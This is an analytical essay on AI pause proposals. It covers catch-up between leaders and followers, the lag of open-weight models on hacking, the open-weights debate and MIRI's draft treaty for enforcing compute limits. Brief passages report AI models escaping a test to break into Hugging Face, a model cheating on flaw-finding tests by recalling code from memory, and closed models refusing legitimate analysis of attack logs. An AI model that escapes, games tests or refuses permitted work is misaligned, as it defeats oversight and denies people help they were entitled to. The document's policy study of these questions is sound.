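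Favaro and Clark set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to check that the others had. The agreement would also have to state what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark consider training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and they point out that anyone who secretly carried on could inherit the lead. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it gains from making its own restraint conditional on everyone else's, but a rival would be in a position to take over the lead even if Anthropic had no such motive.

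The case against a pause by a whole country is weaker, because it depends on what a foreign rival does after catching up. *America First* points out a tension between two claims that the same people sometimes make, that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones and that China would overtake America if America slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The essay presents this as speculation and offers little evidence beyond a few social media posts.

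### Matching the leader and passing it

MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would take six months to match the leader. The company can copy the leader until it catches up, but to go further it has to find out for itself what works and pay for the experiments that fail.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a simple model. Suppose the leader halts with a capability gap *G* between it and the follower. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount *a* through its own research, and also a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains by learning from the leader. The second source dries up as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. The follower then draws level after

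*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

While the leader was still moving and the follower was keeping pace, the follower's lag in time was *G*/(*a* + *δG*). *T* is longer than that lag unless all the follower's progress comes from its own research. The table applies the two formulas to a follower six months behind. The last column also follows from the model, since once the follower catches up, it advances only through its own research.

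| Share of follower's progress from its own research | Months to match a halted leader | Months the follower then needs for one month of the leader's former progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 |
| 20% | 12 | 5 |
| 10% | 15 | 10 |

MIRI estimates that a follower would match the leader within six months of a halt. In these terms, that is how quickly a follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up, and it would then pass the leader without slowing down. A follower that relied mostly on copying would take longer to catch up and would then advance slowly.

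Gan's preferred case is close to the third row. He also builds a fuller version in which computing power keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. In that version, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability. If the leader paused for three years, the follower would pass it. But the leader's stock of chips would have grown during the pause, so it would be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, less than four months after restarting.

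However, nobody has measured the 13 percent. Gan took a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and worked out how much copying would make the two consistent. If a Chinese company would instead match a halted leader in seven months, the same equations imply that nearly three-quarters of its progress comes from its own research. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The model is useful because it shows that the dispute is about how much of a follower's progress would continue if the leader halted.

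Keeping the lead would not make a unilateral halt safe either. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and a twelve-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, cuts this to 29 percent. That assumes that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the pause only reduces the risk from 99 to 94 percent. The inputs are guesses, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values. A country that fears superintelligence from any source therefore gains little from pausing while a slower rival keeps working towards it.

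### How fast a follower would move on its own

The best evidence that a Chinese follower would slow down concerns computing power, which developers need for the many experiments that lead to better methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis predicting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. But Nvidia's output is not the same as what American developers can use, and Chinese companies also train on Nvidia chips, some of them rented abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

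However, a company that matches the leader's model also gains a research tool as good as the leader's. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software. A follower with a model that good might make discoveries faster than its record suggests, though it would still need chips to run the model and test its ideas.

A follower also has to want to go further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Anthropic describes the Chinese government as highly motivated to become the leading AI power. Both could be right, since a government can want the strongest AI industry without aiming at superintelligence. What China does while it is behind is weak evidence of what it would do if the United States stopped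 and gave it a chance to take the lead.

The historical record does not settle whether followers would catch up with a leader that stopped, because the leaders kept advancing throughout the period in which researchers have measured followers' lags. The closest test would be to see how Chinese models progress while American companies block distillation, but restrictions on overseas chips began at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown.

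## What releasing model weights makes irreversible

Rivals who want to match the leader need chips, researchers and months of work, but someone who downloads published weights needs only a computer that can run them. One release can therefore give everyone a capability that only a large company could have trained, and according to step 3 of the argument, nobody can then take it back.

### What a download changes

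Most people use closed models through the developer's service. Their requests run on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block requests, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew its models this way under the Commerce Department's order of June 2026.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's involvement, where nobody else sees the requests. They can also remove the developer's safeguards and pass copies on. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that developers permanently lose these controls when they release a model's weights.

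A government could still order download sites to delete a model, and most companies would probably obey an order to stop using it. That would make the model harder to find, but it would not remove copies that people had already saved, and those who meant harm would be the least likely to delete theirs. Some monitoring would also remain possible, because many people run open models through commercial hosting companies, which can watch their customers. But anyone who wants to avoid this can run the model elsewhere.

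American legislators ran into the same limit in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that offers AI models for download. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut a model down. The bill covers only models that companies host. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2*, an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch.

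Developers' lack of control over released weights also benefits legitimate users. AISI notes that these users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it. Some kinds of safety research require access to the weights.

Releasing a model's weights does not let everyone use it equally well. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At one byte per weight, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, as much as roughly a hundred high-end gaming graphics cards have, so most users would have to rent computers or pay a host. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

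Others can also improve released models by continuing the post-training. The developer's safety tests cover the model as it was at release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To use the time before a capability becomes freely available, people need to know how long it will last. Several groups have measured the *lag*, the time between the first model to reach a capability and the first open-weight model to match it. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and AISI used its own hacking tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Alexander Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) used a separate index for cybersecurity. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, as Scher did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made its own estimate, reported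 in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| What the researchers compared | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 | Best one available each day | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
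| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| NIST's cybersecurity estimate | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | The Straits Times |

Both GLM models come from Z.AI.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI's researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Because scores are uncertain, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This rule is lenient, and if an open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between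 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the six-month figure may be more accurate.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks, and because a model with the hacking skills may still stall through poor long-term planning. The networks also had no active defenders.

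In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap widened from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Together, these measurements show no clear trend.

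A steady lag also depends on steady progress at the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict when open models would match them. In August Epoch AI wrote that open-weight models had not yet reached that level and that the break in the trend made the lag hard to forecast. Some evidence that the gap was closing came in September, when, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos.

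By that measure, a Chinese company had published a model close to Anthropic's restricted one within about five months. On longer attacks, though, GLM-5.3 was much further behind. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

#### What the figures may miss

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people running them may use hosting companies that serve degraded versions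 of open models.

Testers also have to separate skill from memory. Irregular examined successful runs from one flaw-finding test and found that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the finding makes the scores less informative but doesn't clearly favour either side.

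These lags don't show what happens when an attacker can afford many more attempts with the weaker model. In November 2026 WIRED reported a comparison by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax relayed the details. Vals built two simulated company networks. In one, a model had to break in through a public website, and in the other, it had to compromise one company to reach a second. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only to approved customers completed about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent.

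DeepSeek's model matched or slightly beat OpenAI's on some tasks. Most of the gap between the two models came from the harder network, where OpenAI's completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 in computing with DeepSeek's open model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's restricted one, so someone could make at least five attempts with the open model for the price of one with the restricted model. Extra attempts help with steps that a model sometimes gets right, but they may not help with steps it cannot do at all.

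The test covered only two networks and no real companies. It also compared models at one moment, so it does not measure the lag between them in months. Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security firm Edera, pointed out that American laboratories may have stronger models they have not released.

The cost difference appears in other tests too. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was much weaker on that test.

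### Whether defenders need open weights

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others responded on 24 July with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google signed within days, and by early August the letter had 235 signatories (Simon Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

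The signatories accept the core of step 3. They write that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models let many teams look for flaws and fix them. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and if only a few companies supply advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure.

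Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of an attack on the company, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. One of these was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed that a ban on Chinese models would have removed that option.

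This shows that defenders need a capable model that will carry out the task. It is weaker evidence that the model's weights must be public, because a closed developer could have approved Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that give selected defenders access to restricted models. But a small organisation can use open weights during an emergency without asking anyone.

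Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, also opposes a ban. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI, which it could do whether or not it publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse, where he thinks open weights may carry more risk because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release.

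He disagrees with the signatories about how comparable access affects defenders. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, particularly in biology. He would restrict chip sales to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, so China would have to agree to them.

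Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia, which led the campaign for the letter, sells chips to those who train or run models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. That doesn't settle whether their arguments are right. But the letter makes a weak comparison between open weights and open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. People cannot read a model's weights as they read code. And if researchers find a weakness in an open model's safeguards, the developer can publish a better version, but anyone can keep using the old one, including people who want to exploit the weakness.

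A stronger argument for parity comes from Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, who says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Equal access to models therefore does not give both sides equal ability to use them, nor does it establish which capabilities are safe to publish. Amodei's proposal to test first fits step 3 better than the letter does, since a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

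### What could still stop the spread

*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, has the subheading "Attempts at control are futile." This is close to true for models that people have already downloaded. A future model will spread the same way only if someone trains it and decides to publish it.

Few companies can do that. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, strong open-weight models from the winter of 2025–26, each took 4–6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about 500 times what the small group in the earlier worked example could afford. Chinese companies dominate the field, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted.

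Companies also choose which model weights to publish. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but in April 2026 offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, though not the larger Qwen3-Max. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. A company that is behind gains users by giving a model away, while a company with one of the best models can charge for it. If that explains the pattern, companies that are now behind may publish less as they catch up, even without new laws.

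If only one company stopped releasing model weights, little would change. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released earlier, matched one from November 2025. If Z.AI had kept GLM-5.2 closed and no other open model had been better than V4-Pro, the hacking ability of open models in June would have been about ten weeks further behind.

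If all the leading publishers stopped releasing weights, the effect would be much larger, at least on small groups, which would have to train their own models instead of downloading each new capability. By the formula in the worked example, a group with 10²² FLOP would wait about five and a half years to match a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ if the compute needed fell 3× a year, and 2.7 years if it fell 10×. The measured lag while companies keep publishing is four to seven months. The stop would do much less to slow a large company or a state, which could train its own model. Any company able to do that could also start publishing, so the stop would have to include newcomers. Thieves could also release weights that the owner had kept private. Mowshowitz would rather let selected researchers examine a model's weights without publishing them, but he warns that even this could lead to a leak.

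The government of the country where a publisher is based has the most influence over a release. A US ban on using a Chinese model would leave its weights online for everyone else, while an order from Beijing to Chinese developers could prevent the release. Beijing has reasons to hesitate, because open weights have won Chinese companies users around the world. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on AI and biological weapons, which threaten it too. Beijing could block only models that fail a test for a particular danger and leave the rest free to download.

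A later agreement could not undo earlier releases. If publishers had stopped in early 2026, the best open model for hacking would have been weaker than GLM-5.2. If they stopped now, everyone would keep GLM-5.3 and could go on improving it.

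## Stopping the frontier and stopping the spread are different aims

An agreement to stop publishing weights wouldn't prevent companies from building stronger models in private, and existing models could still spread under an agreement to stop building stronger ones. People arguing about AI policy often treat the two aims as one. When Toner pressed people who called for non-proliferation, she often found they worried at least as much about AI systems taking control as about terrorists. She suspects they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable.

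### What a policy can aim at

Toner separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets because their costs move in opposite directions. Training the best model costs more every year, so a government that wants to track or limit the best models can concentrate on the few organisations with enough chips. Matching an existing level of capability keeps getting cheaper, so a government that wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox with an AI's help has to watch more people over time.

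Toner compares the spread of AI with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons, in which a bomb needs steadily less uranium and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the advanced plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and catch less. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but she thinks AI does. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

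The uranium comparison concerns only fixed capabilities. Toner writes that her argument "does not apply to anything related to frontier targets". Chip export controls cannot prevent someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but she thinks they could much more realistically limit how many countries or companies can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also excludes the risk of AI takeover. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there, because societies have a lot of experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of living with machines more capable than people. A halt is a frontier policy, and most of its supporters want it because they fear takeover. Anyone who uses the uranium comparison against a halt therefore needs another argument, which Toner does not supply.

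Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly distinguish absolute from relative limits. A rule set at a fixed level of capability covers more and more small developers as costs fall, and might one day cover individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They think a rule that applies only to whoever is ahead at the time may remain workable.

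### Open, private and unreached capabilities

Bernardi and colleagues describe the path from AI to harm as a chain. A developer creates a capability, people gain access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes some initial harm, and further damage follows. A halt acts on the first link and access restrictions act on the second. Defence, in a broad sense, acts on the rest by making misuse harder to attempt, less likely to succeed and less damaging when it does. Each policy's effect depends on how far along the chain a capability has come.

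| Capability | What a halt does | What access restrictions do | What defence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in open weights | Nothing, because people keep their copies | Very little, beyond monitoring by hosting companies | Nearly all the remaining work |
| Reached but held privately | Leaves it in existence, for followers to match | Delay its spread | Prepares for its spread, with help from the private models |
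| Not yet reached by anyone | Prevents it for as long as the halt holds | Nothing, until somebody builds it | Prepares on the basis of forecasts |

Tests show that some hacking abilities have been limited to private models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a benchmark based on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The benchmark scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat the open-weight GLM-5.2 but scored far below the American models and could not manage the hardest levels. At the time of the test, the American developers could still decide who used the abilities that only their models had.

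Access restrictions matter most for these private capabilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a rule requiring American laboratories to hold back each new model for safety testing. If they held models back six months longer, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap between the two countries might stay the same or even widen. The capability would reach the public later, but the laboratories would keep building stronger models at the same speed.

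Companies can also make their models harder to copy while selling access to them. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop customers from recording the files it edits and the tests it runs on their machines, then training another model on that record. Coding ability is therefore hard to protect this way, and both software attacks and automated AI research depend on it.

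It is also uncertain which capabilities AI has already reached. Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, developers may not find all of a model's dangerous capabilities before it is in wide use. A halt cannot prevent a capability that already exists, unnoticed, in a released model.

### If everyone stopped on the same day

Suppose every developer in the world agrees to a halt and stops on the same day. Nobody may train a model more capable than the best existing one, but followers may still train models up to that level. This version is less favourable to a halt than a ban on all large training runs, which would also hold followers where they were. When the halt begins, the best open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, the range AISI measured for hacking.

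If open models lag the frontier by six months and followers keep their pace, people who use only open models would notice no difference for the first six months of a halt. New open models would keep matching what the leaders had six months earlier. Open models would then reach the level where the frontier stopped and stay there. Two years after the halt date, they would have matched models that the leaders built 18 months after that date if there had been no halt.

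After a halt, the number of people who can use models as capable as the leaders' would keep growing. Developers would find ways to run such models on smaller computers, and attempted attacks would get cheaper. Defenders might face more attackers each year, but none would have a general model more capable than the leaders' models were on the day of the halt.

Defenders who had been using private models would lose their advantage in quality. In effect, a halt is an agreed version of the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. Toner mentions people who hope to use each generation of models to defend against attacks that use the previous one, such as GPT-6-level security against GPT-5-level hacking. She thinks this could work to some extent. In the worked case, it would stop working after six months.

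The main drawback of a halt for defenders is that new private models no longer renew their advantage. But while the frontier keeps moving, attackers get something similar to each new private model six months after it appears. After a halt, attackers catch up one last time, and defensive work that takes longer than six months is still useful when it is finished. A defender who mainly needs a better program for finding software flaws may prefer a moving frontier. A hospital that has to replace old equipment, or a government that has to build vaccine factories, probably gains more from a halt. Even a better model may not help defenders enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

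Defenders might also keep an advantage in quantity, because a halt leaves existing systems in use and the leaders would still own most of the chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He argues that America could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, even if the two countries' models were equally good. His argument concerns a slowdown by the United States alone, but the arithmetic also applies when both countries stop. Having more AI defenders helps with searching code and monitoring networks, but it helps less against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

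### What the case takes for granted

The six-month timetable assumes that followers keep their pace, but researchers measured the lag while followers had new models to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow so closely. It draws on the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which calculated that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months and thought distillation recovered about half of that. In the worked case, followers could still learn from the leaders' last models but not from newer ones, so the final stretch might be slower, which would give defenders more time than the case allows.

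Other errors would make the case too optimistic. Leading companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The best models on the day of the halt would then be more capable than any the public had seen, so open models would have more room to improve before catching up than public test scores suggest. Somebody could also steal and publish the leading companies' weights, which would end the lag in a day.

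The case also assumes that research on better algorithms stops. A halt that only capped developers' computing power would slow the frontier without freezing it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software, which includes data, fine-tuning and techniques for using a finished model. That assumption is close to the *Rosetta Stone* estimates, in which better methods account for slightly more than half of frontier progress. At that rate, the frontier would still make more than six months of progress at its old pace each year, even with constant computing power.

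That is probably too high. The estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power for experiments each year, and Josephson and colleagues found that some improvements in algorithms are of little use without large training runs. Some progress would still continue, and not only among the leaders. Toner raises the possibility that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If that happened during a halt, attackers would gain an ability that nobody had when the halt began, without a new training run.

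Specialised models are another exception, because the halt in this case covers only general AI. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. They think similar tools could become important in developing biological weapons. New biological threats could therefore still appear during the halt.

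Finally, every developer has to comply. In an essay on pacing the frontier, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. His warning concerns a slowdown by one side. The worked case has no unpaced project, but a single secret one would change the result.

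### Why falling costs do not show that somebody will build the next level

In the worked case, the first three steps of the argument from inevitable spread can all be true even if the frontier stops advancing, because they describe only what happens to capabilities that already exist.

The formula for falling compute requirements has the same limit. It starts from *C*₀, the compute used by the first model to reach a capability, and nobody can measure *C*₀ until that model exists. MIRI could therefore estimate a fall of 16× to 60× a year only for scores that models had already reached. This means MIRI can consistently publish some of the fastest estimates of catch-up progress and also campaign for a halt.

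The evidence on rivals has a similar limit. Anthropic, again arguing for tighter chip controls, says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal or better. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says China is expected to have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos within months, and advises anyone worried about the most powerful American AI to expect the same from China about six months later. That rule is reasonable for models that already exist, but it doesn't predict when a model that nobody has built would arrive.

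The best reply is that cheaper training helps followers copy and also lets more developers attempt the next step themselves. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which had been at the frontier in 2020. Most of these organisations were not trying to lead the field, but a halt fails if even one developer goes past the limit. Pilz and colleagues argue that even if the leading companies recognise that a model would be uncontrollable and hold it back, the ability to create one still spreads, which greatly increases the risk that somebody eventually does. They expect a long pause to need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and they doubt that even this would give full control.

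How soon this becomes a problem depends on which costs keep falling. Suppose a training run able to push past the halted frontier would cost 100 times what a mid-sized developer can afford on the day of the halt. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year and nothing else improves, the developer could afford the run after about 17.5 years. If better methods also cut the compute needed by 3× a year, the wait is 3.4 years. At 10× a year, Ho's best guess for catch-up progress, it is 1.8 years.

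The two shorter waits are probably too short, because they are based on rates for developers who could learn from a leader, and a developer going past a halted frontier would have no leader. But as well as its own improvements, that developer could use methods that other people published before the halt or found after it, which would also bring the cost down.

The reply also implies that Toner's uranium comparison could apply later. A halt begins as a frontier policy, because only a few organisations could break it. As the cost of passing its fixed limit falls over the years, it becomes a rule about a fixed capability that many organisations could reach. That change could take a few years if research on algorithms continues freely, or more than a decade if research stops and only chips improve.

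## How a halt would be enforced as training gets cheaper

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is designed to keep a halt enforceable for decades as training costs fall. Scher and colleagues wrote it as a full legal text with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. It sets out enforcement in more detail than any other proposal for a halt, so it is a good test of step 5, the claim that any halt would either fail or have unacceptable drawbacks.

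### Limits on training and on chips

The draft limits the total FLOP that a developer may use in a training run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, lets officials examine its code and data, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
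| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Companies have already trained models above the upper limit in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Unlike the halt in the previous section's worked case, the draft would also stop followers from matching the frontier.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the FLOP limit low because of this uncertainty, and because developers will be able to do more with 10²⁴ FLOP by the time a treaty takes effect. They also limit further training of existing models because many of these have open weights. They accept that governments cannot stop people from running a model they have downloaded, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

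To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip Nvidia makes for AI data centres. Anyone whose linked chips are more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their maximum speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. They would reach the limit on further training in about ten weeks, so the chip rule protects that limit much less well.

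Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them to declared sites and list them. The largest data centres are easy to find from their buildings and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Governments would have to find small clusters through sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that even the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would be hard to enforce, and that it might have to come down to 8.

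New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce these processors. Officials would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could cap yearly production so that no country builds a stockpile. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has begun to develop its own supply chain, but they don't think this makes monitoring infeasible.

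Inspectors would also have to check that the chips were running existing models, not training new ones. With present methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still letting the chips run models. Inspectors could measure power use or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not be confident that no training was taking place, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect secure remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would need to be on site at first.

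These checks may also become less reliable over time. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research concedes that indirect methods are hard to protect against deliberate cheating, especially as algorithms become more efficient.

### Enforcement against members and outsiders

A council would govern the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could take new measures only if both agreed. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But because both must agree, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence agencies and giving them everything the coalition's technical staff collect. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum.

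Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. This gives outsiders a reason to join, since members may own and make chips under supervision. If a country or group seemed to be working towards superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacking country would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory or try to change the government.

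Scher and colleagues note that an agreement could leave such threats implicit, but they state them openly because they think the agreement depends on deterrence. Relying on deterrence worsens the drawback discussed in step 5, because a strike on a nuclear-armed country, perhaps over a false suspicion, could start a war.

### Why the draft restricts research

All of this assumes that training a dangerous model takes a lot of chips. If methods improve while the FLOP limit stays the same, developers can train more capable models every year without breaking the rules. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit. As in the earlier worked example, it would have to fall from *L*₀ to *L*₀ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years, where *r* is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

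The draft uses the historical estimate of 3× a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. A month after the draft appeared, Scher's own best guess for catch-up progress was 20× a year, which would require a limit of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ after three years. That is far below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring, and a single H100 could perform that many FLOP in a day and a half.

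Scher and colleagues conclude that, as training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Toner's uranium comparison describes this situation, which Scher and colleagues would avoid by slowing the research that makes training cheaper.

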